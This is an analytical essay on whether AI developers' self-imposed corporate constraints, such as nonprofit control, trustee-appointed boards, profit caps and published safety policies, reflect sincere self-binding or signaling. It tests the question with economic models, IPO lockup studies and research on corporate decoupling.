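# Sincere Self-Binding or Signaling: Testing the Corporate Constraints of AI Developers, 2015–2026

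## Self-binding and signaling as explanations

Since 2015 several leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted rules that limit what they may later do. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, put its business under a nonprofit and capped the profits its investors could draw. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a group of trustees the power to choose most of its board. Google published a list of uses it would not build AI for. Companies seldom volunteer for such limits, and there are two common explanations of why these companies did. The founders may have wanted to stop their future selves and their successors from giving way under pressure. Or they may have wanted recruits, customers, investors and legislators to trust the company.

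Sincere self-binding and signaling can produce the same act. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes who could fill the seven seats on Anthropic's board shortly before the company filed to sell shares to the public. Common shareholders could fill two, preferred shareholders one, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, four. A founder who fears that in five years, with billions of dollars at stake, she will talk herself into releasing something dangerous would want people with no money in the company to control a majority of the seats. A founder without that fear would want the same thing if he had noticed that safety-minded engineers and nervous officials like to see independent trustees.

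### Self-binding

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how a person can gain by giving up options. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, or forfeit $5,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. The bet works only if the seller can see it, and even then the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. Schelling observed that such a contract mostly moves the negotiation to somebody else, who the buyer hopes will be harder to reach or persuade. A founder who gives trustees a veto does the same thing, and the strength of the veto depends largely on how firmly the trustees refuse to waive it.

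Schelling's buyer limits his own options to beat an opponent, whereas Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast to guard against himself, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (2003), calls the first kind of precommitment strategic and the second nonstrategic. He sums up the traditional picture of the second as a calm decision that prevents impassioned ones later. The philosopher Bruno Verbeek gives Elster's definition: a person commits herself if she acts now so that her later options are a proper subset of those she would otherwise have had. A board's good intentions have the same weakness as a personal resolution to behave well. On Elster's view, people choose what they prefer at the time, so a resolution lapses once the preference changes.

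For a company the temptation is mostly money, and it can work without anyone becoming less ethical. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the process amoral drift, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, retells their argument. A bidder offers to buy a public company and raise its profits by dropping a costly ethical commitment. Each shareholder has too few votes to decide the outcome, so she feels no responsibility for it and takes the money, even if she would rather the company kept the commitment. The directors expect this and drop the commitment themselves, so that the bidder has nothing to offer. A founder who foresees this has good reason to want fewer options later. Hart and Zingales suggest writing the commitment into the charter, issuing shares with unequal votes, or installing a board like a charitable foundation's.

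Those remedies all target shareholders. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that AI start-ups face at least as much pressure from their scarce employees and their suppliers, the large technology companies, because both groups hold stakes in future profits.

Elster himself came to doubt how far constitutions are acts of self-binding. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he moved toward the view of the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who had told him that nobody in politics tries to tie his own hands, only other people's. Elster thought that too stark, but closer to the truth about constitutions than his own earlier view, and pointed out that Ulysses constrained others too, by putting wax in the rowers' ears. Much the same is true of corporate charters. A founder who writes one is binding future investors and managers, and the charter will bind the founder too only if it is carefully drafted.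 For companies, then, self-binding has to mean adopting a constraint to stop one's future self or successors from acting differently under pressure.

The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc raises a further difficulty in *Ulysses Unbound* (2026), an essay that shares its title with Elster's book. He asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the poem they can tell easily, because Circe has warned Ulysses about the Sirens and he has passed the warning on to his crew before the ship reaches them. A company has no equivalent of Circe's warning, so when later managers abandon a rule, outsiders can't easily tell whether they gave way to temptation or learned that the rule was a mistake. The managers will probably claim the second in either case.

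### Signaling and cheap talk

The signaling explanation starts from what outsiders cannot see. Michael Spence, in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), modeled an employer who cannot tell able applicants from less able ones before hiring them. Suppose a less able worker is worth 1 to the employer and an able one 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the less able worker *y*, but costs the able one only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached some threshold *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. Then:

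- the less able stay away from education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*
- the able get it if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1

Both conditions hold whenever *y*\* lies between 1 and 2. At 1.5, for instance, a less able applicant who studied would end up with 0.5 instead of 1, while an able one who studies ends up with 1.25. The employer is then right to believe that education marks ability, although education makes nobody more productive in this model. If the threshold falls below 1, the less able study too, and education no longer separates the two groups. It also fails to separate them if it costs both the same, because both then make the same choice.

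A corporate constraint can work as a signal in the same way as education. A binding promise never to sell to some class of customer costs little to a company that had no wish to sell to them and a great deal to one that did, so outsiders can learn something from it about which kind of company they are dealing with. They learn nothing from a constraint that would cost both kinds of company little.

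Spence's model fits corporate constraints imperfectly, because his applicants pay before anyone hires them, while a company often bears the cost of a constraint years later. To describe this difference, *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* borrows a distinction from international relations, made by the political scientist James Fearon. A sender who sinks costs pays now and cannot recover the money, while a sender who ties his hands pays only if he later reneges. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in a brief on costly signals. It gave public commitments to test and evaluate models as an example of tying hands, and large investments in testing facilities as an example of sunk costs. It added costs that fall in installments, such as continuing verification, and up-front costs that the sender can recoup later. Most published safety pledges are cases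 of tying hands, since publishing one costs the company little at the time.

Cheap talk is speech that does not directly affect anyone's payoff. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that it can still convey information. In their example, a firm called Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one, but does not know how able Sally is. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she will tell the truth, and Rayco can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability because it pays better, she will claim high ability either way, and her claim will carry no information.

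A company that says it cares about safety is usually in the second position, at least toward legislators and customers, because careful and careless companies both want to look careful. Recruits may be a partial exception, because a careless company might not want employees who joined for the sake of safety and will object or quit when it is neglected. That gives the company some reason to recruit honestly, but a rather weak one when talent is scarce. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock 2023) argues that statements of ethical commitment can signal ethical intent only if they reliably correlate with ethical behavior among the companies that make them.

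### Where the two coincide, and what sincerity can mean

A founder can want both to bind herself and to win public approval. Schelling noted that pledging one's reputation is sometimes the only available means of commitment, and that it requires publicity because people must know both the promise and the outcome. A founder who wants the public to hold her to a pledge therefore has to advertise it, just as a founder who only wants approval would, so a press release is poor evidence for either explanation.

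Even a founder who wants only trust may have to accept a constraint that really hurts, because an attentive audience will discount one that does not. Signaling means adopting a constraint in order to change what others believe about the company, and those beliefs may be true. It does not require a conscious plan. Spence remarks that a student need not think of himself as signaling, and Rosenstock that a sender may attach no intention to a signal. Schelling admitted that an observer can seldom tell whether someone used such a tactic by calculation, instinct or accident.

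Motives are even harder to read in a company than in one person. One founder may mean the pledge sincerely while a co-founder sees it as good for recruiting. Investors may tolerate it because they assume it will never matter, staff may have joined because of it, and the directors who eventually have to apply it may not have helped write it. Rosenstock leaves open whether the "sender" of a developer's signals is the organization or the individuals in it. If sincerity means what "the company" felt, the question of whether it was sincere probably has no answer.

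It is more useful to define sincerity by the constraint itself. From here on, self-binding is sincere if the company built and kept the constraint so that it would hold even when it hurt the company. By this definition, a founder who cared only about her reputation bound her company sincerely if she created a limit that nobody could remove and the company then honored it, while a founder who fully believed in the limit but left herself an easy way out did not. This is odd, but it seems right for people who have to rely on the constraint.

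### The devices

Founders have used a few devices, often in combination. Under nonprofit control, a charity, which has no owners, appoints the directors of a business that has investors. A purpose trust serves a similar function. It holds property for an aim rather than for named people who can go to court if the trustees neglect them, so its terms must specify who can enforce or end the trust. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds one share in Anthropic, and the agreement that governs it is not public, according to loops.

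Both arrangements create what *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) calls self-appointed mission guardians, people whom investors did not choose and who can override investors for the sake of the company's mission. Fried and Reiter know of only three firms where such guardians faced a sharp conflict with investors from the start: the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's under its owner Unilever, OpenAI, and Anthropic. They call guardians fully insulated if investors cannot remove them, and partly insulated if investors can. The usual worry is that guardians will do too little, because they earn nothing by doing the job well and face constant pressure not to intervene. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may also do too much, and harm both the investors and the mission.

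A special share class carries powers that ordinary shares lack. The LTBT's single share, for example, lets it elect directors. Founders have long used such shares to keep control of their own companies, as Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield did after Ben & Jerry's went public in 1984.

A profit cap changes investors' incentives without changing who controls the company. It sets a maximum return for investors, and profits beyond it go elsewhere, for instance to a parent nonprofit. The cap has little effect until investors reach that maximum, after which they gain nothing by pressing for more profit.

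A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Stockholders still elect those directors unless another arrangement provides otherwise. The Irish Times reported in *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) that Anthropic is set to become the most valuable PBC.

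The last device is the published safety policy, in which a developer states which dangers it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The developer can usually rewrite this policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a graded comparison of AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller policies, but with "weak teeth": some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

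### Other explanations

Some constraints have little to do with self-binding or signaling, most clearly those that come from charity law. By Fried and Reiter's account, only Ben & Jerry's and Anthropic deliberately chose to have guardians. OpenAI has them because it began as a nonprofit, and it cannot easily discard them because Delaware and California still regulate it as one. Tax exemption is also an ordinary reason to start as a charity. When such a constraint survives, regulators may be the reason. Regulation may also explain some changes to safety policies, since the Future of Life Institute noted that companies were expanding theirs as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

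Founders may also want to stay in charge. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company's filing for its public offering creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. One special share would give the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Such voting power can protect a mission from impatient investors, but it can equally protect the founders whatever they decide to do. Seip's remark about binding others fits them rather well.

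Imitation is harder to detect. In their summary of the paper, Fried and Reiter expect any later firm that installs guardians to let a large majority of stockholders dismiss them, as Anthropic does. If a company copied such a structure from a rival, perhaps because its lawyers already had the documents, the choice would reveal little about what the company feared or whom it hoped to impress.

Finally, a legal form can protect the directors. *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report of a TechCrunch story, says that PBC status protects Anthropic's board from lawsuits by angry investors when it makes safety decisions that do not purely serve shareholder value. This helps directors who want to put safety first, but it widens their choices rather than constraining them. Directors who would rather put profit first can do so under the same legal form, as long as they give the public purpose some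 weight.

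## What each explanation predicts

When a company first sells shares to the public, its insiders usually promise not to sell their own for a set period, called a lockup. Financial economists disagree about why, and two of their main explanations are commitment and signaling. Brav and Gompers (2003) studied 2,794 offerings in *The Role of Lockups in Initial Public Offerings* and found that insiders accepted longer lockups where they had more opportunity to harm the new shareholders, which suggests commitment. Brau, Lambson and McQueen (2005) studied 4,013 offerings and found shorter lockups at more transparent companies. This fits signaling, since insiders at a transparent company have less need to signal its quality.

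Yung and Zender (2010), in *Moral hazard, asymmetric information and IPO lockups*, suspected that signaling was the dominant motive at some companies and commitment at others. Investors who know little about a company will buy its shares only at a discount, so if insiders were signaling, longer lockups should go with bigger discounts. If insiders were committing themselves, the length of the lockup should not depend on the discount, but insiders who kept more shares should need shorter lockups. Small companies and those with little-known underwriters fitted the signaling prediction, while large companies and those with reputable underwriters fitted the commitment prediction. To tell the motives apart, Yung and Zender needed facts from outside the lockup contracts that one motive would affect and the other would not.

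There are far too few AI developers to calculate correlations like these, but the same approach works on a single company if the two explanations predict different conduct. In what follows, a sincere company wants its constraint to hold even when it hurts the company's interests, and a signaling company wants only the trust the constraint brings.

### When adopting a constraint is informative

Adopting a constraint separates the two kinds of company when

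net cost to the sincere company < benefit of being believed < cost to the signaling company.

The sincere company's cost is a net one because it cares about whatever the constraint protects, and so gets something for its money.

Suppose being believed is worth 50 to either company. The constraint has a 0.1 chance of ever binding, and if it binds and holds, the company loses 1,000. But the company may escape this loss by amending the rule or persuading the trustees to waive it. The sincere company thinks three quarters of the loss is worth accepting, so it counts only the remaining quarter as a loss.

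| Chance of escape | Expected cost to the signaling company | Net cost to the sincere company | Who adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10 | 2.5 | Both |
| 0.2 | 0.1 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 80 | 20 | Only the sincere company |

The figure of 20 assumes that the sincere company is as likely to escape as the other one, perhaps because its investors can force a change. If it never escaped, its net cost would be 25, which is still well under 50.

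With these numbers, the constraint separates the companies as long as the chance of escape is below one half. At a 0.2 chance of escape, the loss has to be at least 625 to deter the signaling company, but no more than 2,500, or it would deter the sincere company too. So a founder who refuses a very drastic constraint may still be sincere.

The chance that the constraint will bind, as the founders estimated it at the time, matters just as much. If they put it at 0.01, the strict version costs the signaling company only 8, so the company adopts it. A start-up can readily promise away enormous profits that it does not expect to make. The signaling company would also accept the strict constraint if being believed were worth 100. People relying on the constraint should then have some protection, because the company would have only a one-in-five chance of escaping when the constraint bound.

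Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, derives a similar condition for states that join a treaty organization. In Martin's model, a reliable state gains more from cooperation than an unreliable one, and the organization can punish members who break their word, but only hard enough to deter the reliable ones. To separate the two types, an entry fee must be higher than what an unreliable state would gain by joining and cheating, or unreliable states will join too. It must also be lower than what a reliable state gains from cooperating, or no state will join. A low fee is most dangerous when existing members believe that most applicants are reliable, because they then cooperate with every state that joins.

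*Corporate Governance as a Commitment and Signalling Device* (Baglioni, 2007) comes closer to the corporate case. It considers owners who sell part of a company, keep control, and may afterwards enrich themselves at the new shareholders' expense. They can adopt a governance rule that gives an independent party some probability of making the relevant decisions instead. That probability is in effect one minus the chance of escape. If the probability of independent control is too low, dishonest owners adopt the rule along with honest ones, as long as enough owners are honest to make imitation worthwhile. Baglioni observes that almost all Italian listed companies had at least one independent director, and that such a common practice may not restrain owners much.

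The model also predicts that the owners who adopt a strong rule are those with the least temptation to divert company resources and those with the most. Investors know that an owner who has kept only a small stake will divert a great deal, so they pay less for the shares. That owner does better by giving up the option to divert. Owners with a moderate temptation do not adopt the rule. Obvious temptations are therefore no reason to think a company's constraint is a sham, since such a company may have the strongest reason to want one.

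### Cost

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test comes if the public benefit becomes costly. If self-binding is sincere, the company will bear the cost even when few people are watching. If the company is signaling, it should have chosen constraints whose costs are distant or recovered through sales, and it should try to escape any others. A large loss would separate the two explanations if the company foresaw it, could have avoided it and had little prospect of recovering it.

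The most common mistake here is to credit a company for keeping a promise it never wanted to break. Martin describes a similar case from international finance. States that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty promise to avoid certain currency practices, such as interfering with payments. Beth Simmons found that the states that complied were mainly those that could do so easily. Jana von Stein then modeled which states had signed and concluded that the promise itself did little to constrain them, so most of those that complied would have behaved the same way without it.

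A constraint that never bound is also weak evidence for signaling. The founders may have meant it to guard against a danger that happened not to arise, as people do when they buy fire insurance. In such a case, outsiders can judge only the constraint's design.

The cost of refusing a customer should be reduced by any revenue the company expected to gain from the refusal. Suppose a company turns down a contract worth 100 and gains 70 in new subscriptions from people who admire the decision, for a net cost of 30. If it expected those subscriptions, it knew the refusal would cost little. If they came as a surprise, it was willing to lose the full 100, which is much better evidence of sincerity. Judging a refusal therefore requires knowing what managers expected when they decided, which they seldom publish. A refusal is more convincing if it was made in private or when the public sided with the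 customer, because the company then had less reason to expect a gain.

Audiences are not always good at this discounting. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* reports experiments in which costs that the sender could later reduce made signals more credible even when the costs were low, so public admiration for a sacrifice is a poor measure of its size.

Small early sacrifices deserve suspicion for another reason. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they do not know. That person becomes credible by behaving reliably for long enough, and may eventually gain by exploiting that credibility. A patient signaling company would accept a run of modest losses to be trusted when the stakes were high. To distinguish a sincere company from a signaling one, a loss must therefore be large compared with what the company could gain by giving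 way, and a long series of small losses is not equivalent evidence.

### Loosening

A signaling company should keep a constraint while it is easy to follow and loosen it when following it first requires a real sacrifice, or shortly before. A sincere company should keep the constraint past that point. It may change the rule at other times, but it should then be able to point to something it has learned, and the new rule should be about as strict as the old one. The time between the first real sacrifice and the loosening therefore matters most.

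Signaling also predicts that a company will loosen a constraint when it no longer needs the trust, even if the constraint has become no more expensive to keep. Lockups are a good example. Underwriters can let insiders sell before the period ends, and Kelly, Lv and Twite (2024), in *Early Release from Lockup*, found that they did so in 12.9 percent of offerings between 1988 and 2021. Up to the day of release, the shares of these companies had beaten those of similar companies by an average of 16.1 percent. From then until the end of the lockup, the difference was close to zero. Investors had apparently learned what they needed to know by the time of the release, so the lockup was no longer needed as a signal.

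Nobody was cheated in that case because the uncertainty had gone, but it usually remains when a company drops a safety pledge. A company that drops a pledge soon after closing a funding round, or after legislators have shelved a bill, may have got what it wanted from the pledge while the danger is as great as before. Outsiders should therefore check what the company was asking of investors and legislators when it made the pledge, and whether it had received this by the time it dropped the pledge.

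A change to a rule is not always a betrayal, since companies do sometimes find out that a rule was mistaken, for instance when a test turns out not to measure the intended danger. The problem, as with Pelc's shipmates, is that managers will say this whether or not it is true. The direction of the changes is a useful check. People who are learning should sometimes discover that a rule was too lax, so if every revision allows the company to do more, learning is a poor explanation. Learning is a better explanation if the evidence was public before the rule became burdensome, or if it persuaded experts with no stake in the company. Gaps between a company's rules and its practice are not always deliberate either. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen's *Faking It or Muddling Through?* found that some resulted from confusion and others from calculation.

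A company may also use an exit that it wrote into the rule at the start. Martin, drawing on work by Downs and Rocke, explains why sincere parties would want one. The benefits of cooperation rise and fall, and if the penalties for breaking an agreement stay high through a bad period, members may leave altogether. A somewhat imperfect agreement can therefore last longer than a perfect one. A developer might promise to hold back a model until it passes certain tests, unless a regulator approves it first. If a regulator does, releasing the model does not loosen the rule.

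How much credit a planned exit deserves depends on its wording and its date. If the clause says "unless a regulator approves it", outsiders can check whether a regulator has. "Unless circumstances change materially" permits almost anything if the company decides what is material, and a company that uses such a clause has in effect loosened its constraint. An exit clause that the company added a month before using it is an amendment to the constraint.

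Replacement is harder to judge, because the new policy is often longer and better written than the old one. One test is whether the company may now do a specific act that the old rule forbade. If a numerical limit has become a promise to weigh the risks, the company may do more than before, even if the new policy adds many pages of procedure. If the new rule forbids the same acts by other means, the change is neutral and may even be an improvement. A company can also loosen a rule without changing its text, by reinterpreting a key term or failing to appoint the people who were supposed to apply the rule.

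### Amendment rights

The result in the example above depended mostly on the chance of escape, which amendment rights largely determine. Outsiders can also examine these rights on the day the company adopts a constraint, provided the terms are public, while the other tests mostly have to wait until the constraint requires a sacrifice.

The facts to collect are who may change the rule, by what vote, with how much notice, and whether the people who would gain from loosening it can do so alone. A sincere company should prevent that by giving a veto to somebody with nothing to gain, and should announce changes early enough for people to object. A signaling company should keep the power for itself or leave it with investors who will want to loosen the rule when the company does. A real transfer of power to people who might refuse, and whom the company cannot easily replace, would distinguish a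 sincere company from a signaling one.

Formal independence is not enough to protect directors or trustees from influence. Baglioni lists ways a large shareholder can get around a governance rule, including influencing the choice of independent directors and colluding with managers. Trustees are also open to influence if they depend on the company for information, or if they serve short terms and hope for another. A notice period helps a little even where the company can change the rule alone, because it prevents a quiet change and gives employees and journalists time to react.

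The lockup studies offer some evidence on whether it matters who can lift a restriction. Some underwriting agreements let managers sell early once certain conditions hold, without the underwriter's permission. Among companies whose lockups were released early, Kelly and colleagues found such clauses in 14 percent of agreements from 1996 to 2011 and 76 percent since 2012. Where managers could release themselves in this way, the shares did slightly worse afterwards, as one would expect if managers sometimes sold because they knew of bad news. The effect was only marginally significant, so it is weak evidence that they did.

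Founders who want to stay in charge permanently will also write rules that nobody else can alter, so a rule that is hard to change is not necessarily sincere. Corporate lawyers have long disagreed about provisions that protect directors from removal. Many studies found that these provisions entrench managers and make companies less valuable, but *Commitment and Entrenchment in Corporate Governance*, by Cremers, Masconale and Sepe, presents evidence against that view. Distinguishing commitment from entrenchment requires checking whether the rule constrains the founders as well as the investors.

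A sincere company might also adopt a rule that is easy to change. Nobody knew how to write a safety policy for advanced AI when the first ones came out, so locking in a first draft would have been foolish. But a sincere company could still let outsiders veto changes that weaken the policy, while leaving itself free to tighten it. If a company still hasn't granted such a veto after several drafts, inexperience becomes a less convincing excuse.

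### Marketing

Sincere and signaling companies both advertise their constraints, so the accuracy of the publicity distinguishes them much better than the amount. A company that expects to be held to a constraint has a reason to describe it correctly, including any ways out of it, because an overstatement will embarrass it later. A signaling company gains most from publicity that makes the constraint sound stronger than the legal text does. Gaps between the publicity and the text therefore suggest signaling, as do terms that the company will not disclose. A trust whose agreement outsiders cannot read may be very strict, but they have no particular reason to assume so.

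American courts often treat broad statements about social and environmental matters as puffery, meaning talk too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. *ESG Securities Fraud* (Park, 2025) describes how this doctrine defeats claims that a company misled its shareholders about such risks. A slogan on a website therefore carries little legal risk, while a specific statement in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can be expensive if it is false.

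Companies know that a statement in a securities filing carries more legal risk than one made elsewhere. Amazon, Alphabet, Facebook, Intel and three others told the SEC that they supported mandatory climate disclosure but asked it to keep the information out of their annual and quarterly filings. According to Trellis' *Can ESG disclosures get you sued?*, they feared lawsuits because climate figures rest on estimates. That worry is reasonable, and it means that a company willing to repeat a promise in a filing gives outsiders more evidence of its intentions than a company that makes the promise only on its blog.

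The law professor James Coleman has already made a comparison of this sort. *Puffery or Promises* (Wong, 2017) explains that he compared what companies told investors in securities disclosures with what they told environmental regulators. For an AI developer, one would compare the announcement of a constraint with the section of a share prospectus that deals with it. If the company announces that a body of trustees will keep it to its mission, but its prospectus says that stockholders may dissolve that body, the announcement gave readers a false impression.

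In a company's filings, only definite statements about who can do what count as evidence. Lawyers list remote risks in filings to protect the company, so a warning that it might one day abandon its policy does not show that it plans to. Nor does a promise become binding because it appears in a filing. ABC News recalls that Google put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, where it had no legal force.

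A company that boasts about its restraint may still be sincere, since boasting can attract recruits who will defend the constraint. The most common misreading of such marketing is to take it as proof of insincerity.

### Weighing the results together

The four tests will often disagree about the same company, so there has to be some way of combining them. Bayes' rule in its odds form is the natural one:

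odds of sincerity after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the company is sincere, divided by its probability if the company is signaling. Suppose an observer gives even odds that a company is sincere, and the company then loosens its constraint the first time the constraint binds. If 30 percent of sincere companies and 80 percent of signaling ones would do this, the ratio is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The odds that the company is sincere fall to 0.375 to 1, a probability of about 27 percent.

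Later the company accepts a large cost rather than give up another part of the constraint. If a sincere company would do this with probability 0.5 and a signaling one with probability 0.1, the likelihood ratio is 5. The odds of sincerity then rise from 0.375 to 1.875, a probability of about 65 percent.

These probabilities are invented, and only the method should carry over to real cases. The 0.3 for sincere companies is this high because people who mean their promises still break some of them. Martin cites a finding that members of military alliances fail to honor their commitments in wartime about a quarter of the time, and presumably some of those members had meant to keep them. Observers who start with different odds will reach different results, but they can agree on the direction of the change. One who began at 20 percent would finish at about 32, and one who began at 80 would finish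 at about 88.

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, recommend this kind of reasoning for single historical cases, but warn that the numbers always involve a good deal of arbitrariness. They also insist on naming the rival explanations instead of just testing a theory against its negation. Their example is a suspect's glove found at a murder scene. The glove proves little if the only other possible culprit is a bitter former spouse who might have planted it, but it proves a lot if the only other possibility is a stranger. "Not sincere" is just as vague an explanation of a company's behavior. If a constraint survives a costly year, that favors sincerity over signaling, because a signaling company would probably have dropped it. It does not favor sincerity over the possibility that a regulator would have punished any change.

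A company can have mixed motives, so a 65 percent probability that it is sincere does not mean that it is 65 percent sincere. Fairfield and Charman suggest splitting such questions into graded hypotheses, from almost entirely one motive, through an even mixture, to almost entirely the other. For most AI developers, the middle of that range is probably the most plausible starting point.

The calculation above wrongly treats the two events as independent. The ratios can be multiplied only if each one takes the earlier evidence as given. A company that has just loosened a pledge and been criticized for it in the press has a new reason to make a conspicuous sacrifice. Among signaling companies that have already loosened once, the chance of accepting a large cost might be 0.3 instead of 0.1. The ratio would then be only 0.5/0.3, and the probability of sincerity would be about 38 percent instead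 of 65.

The tests overlap in other ways. If managers kept the right to amend a rule and later used it to loosen the rule, keeping the right and loosening the rule are partly the same fact. So is publicity that failed to mention the right. An observer who counted these as three independent pieces of evidence against the company would be far too confident. Favorable results overlap too. A founder who gave tough trustees a veto may have had no choice but to comply later, so the fact that the constraint held adds less to what the handover had already shown.

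Hidden conduct is a worse problem, because no calculation can correct for it. When a company drops a profitable project because of its constraint, it usually does so in an unreported meeting, and if the constraint works very well, staff never propose the project. Outsiders then conclude that the constraint had no effect. Evasion is just as easy to miss, because managers can run a required test carelessly, or decide that a new product falls outside a definition, without leaving a public trace.

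These two gaps bias the evidence in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Companies that use restraint as a signal publicize it more eagerly, which makes them look better than they are. Evasion mostly comes to light through lawsuits and former employees, so a company that has been sued will look worse than a rival that behaves the same way but hasn't. Where the public record is thin, the likelihood ratios should stay close to 1.

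Some of the remaining freedom to fool oneself comes from hindsight. An observer who already knows that a company abandoned a pledge can nearly always find some pressure shortly before it, and one who admires the company can nearly always find a reason why the pledge had not really applied. The cases in the following sections therefore keep to a fixed order:

1. Establish the wording of the constraint and the date on which the company adopted it, from the original text wherever that survives. Later descriptions tend to drift toward whatever the company is doing by then.
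2. Find the first date on which the constraint bound, meaning that it forbade something the company would otherwise have done. An offer on the table or a rival's release can fix this date. If there is no such date, the constraint never visibly bound, and the case can count for little beyond its design.
3. Only then look at what happened: whether the company paid, waived the rule, left by an exit it had written beforehand, or rewrote the text.

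Managers may loosen a rule before it constrains the company if they foresee that following it will hurt the business. In that case, the date to compare is when they could first foresee the harm.

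## What the tests show in companies outside AI

Before weighing evidence about a particular company, an observer needs some idea of how often corporate constraints fail to change what companies do. Researchers who study organizations use the term "decoupling" when a company formally adopts a policy but doesn't change its practice. Measuring how often this happens is hard because it requires checking what hundreds of companies did after their announcements, and most early research consisted of case studies. The main exception is a series of studies by James Westphal and Edward Zajac, which covers large American companies, mostly during the 1980s.

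### Incentive plans and share buybacks

*Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) followed 570 of the largest American corporations over two decades in which investors wanted chief executives' pay to depend more on results. Many boards responded with long-term incentive plans, which award an executive shares or cash only if the company meets set targets over three to six years. Chief executives generally prefer less risky pay, so such a plan constrains them, but only once the board makes awards under it. The study found that a substantial number of companies adopted a plan and then used it little or not at all, more often where the chief executive was powerful and where the company had been doing badly. Early adopters were more likely to intend to use their plans, while later ones may have mainly wanted the respectability that plans had acquired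 by then.

A second study, Westphal and Zajac's *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), examined 408 companies and found 197 new plans between 1985 and 1991. The companies made no awards under 102 of these plans (52 percent). Every company that made awards announced the first ones together with the plan, so no company that announced a plan without awards made any later.

Westphal and Zajac then measured how much each company's shares outperformed those of comparable companies after shareholders received notice of the plan. In the table, "explained" plans are those the company justified as a way to align the chief executive's interests with the shareholders'.

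| Average excess return | Plans with awards | Plans without awards |
|---|---|---|
| All plans, two days | 1.85% | 2.13% |
| All plans, about a year | 1.59% | 1.96% |
| Explained plans, two days | 2.15% | 2.83% |
| Other plans, two days | 1.44% | 1.37% |

Investors rewarded empty plans about as much as real ones, and the gain had not faded a year later. Empty plans also eased the pressure from large investors to stop letting the chief executive chair the board. The estimates imply that an empty plan cut the odds of such a change over the next three years by more than half.

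In the earlier model's terms, an empty plan cost almost nothing and being believed was worth roughly 2 percent of the company's market value, so both kinds of company had reason to adopt one. Investors could have noticed the missing awards in the same document that announced the plan, but perhaps they assumed that awards would follow. Westphal and Zajac could observe only whether a board used its plan, and some of the 102 boards may have intended to use theirs and then changed their minds.

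Westphal and Zajac's third study, *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), examined share buyback programs at 412 companies. In these programs, a board authorizes the company to buy a certain number of its own shares, which gives shareholders cash that managers might otherwise spend on expansion or perks. The authorization sets no date, and the company may end up buying nothing. The companies adopted 544 programs between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years. On average, companies had left unbought about 57 percent of the shares authorized under their earlier programs.

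Companies bought fewer shares when the chief executive had more power over the board. Westphal and Zajac measured that power by combining how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined after the chief executive, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. The effect was statistically significant but small. When the chief executive was one standard deviation more powerful than average, companies bought about 0.4 percentage points less of the available shares each year, compared with an average of 9 percent.

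Companies whose directors also sat on the boards of firms with unfulfilled buybacks tended to leave their own unfulfilled, especially under a powerful chief executive. A company that had adopted an empty pay plan was also more likely to neglect a later buyback, so a broken promise on one subject helps predict broken promises on another. Companies in which big institutional shareholders owned more bought back somewhat less stock.

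The 57 percent is a poor estimate of insincerity, however. An authorization permits a purchase without requiring it, and a company may find a better use for the money. Westphal and Zajac answer that such changes of plan would be unlikely to correlate with the chief executive's power. That is a good defense of the correlation, but it does not establish how many of the unbought shares the company had meant to buy.

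### Companies that muddled through

Both explanations of AI companies' constraints assume that somebody at the top knows what the company is doing. Crilly and colleagues tested this assumption on 17 multinationals in seven industries. All 17 had adopted social responsibility policies. The researchers interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, such as regulators, unions and campaign groups, and compared companies that carried out their policies with similar ones that did not.

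They found two patterns among the companies that did not. In three, the gap was deliberate. Outsiders could not easily check what these companies did, their executives saw social responsibility mainly as a way to reduce risk, and the staff responsible for it worked in communications or corporate relations. In another three, outsiders disagreed about what they wanted from the company, its managers disagreed too, and each division or region acted independently. Headquarters at one of these companies knew less about conditions in its Chinese factories than an environmental campaigner who had visited them.

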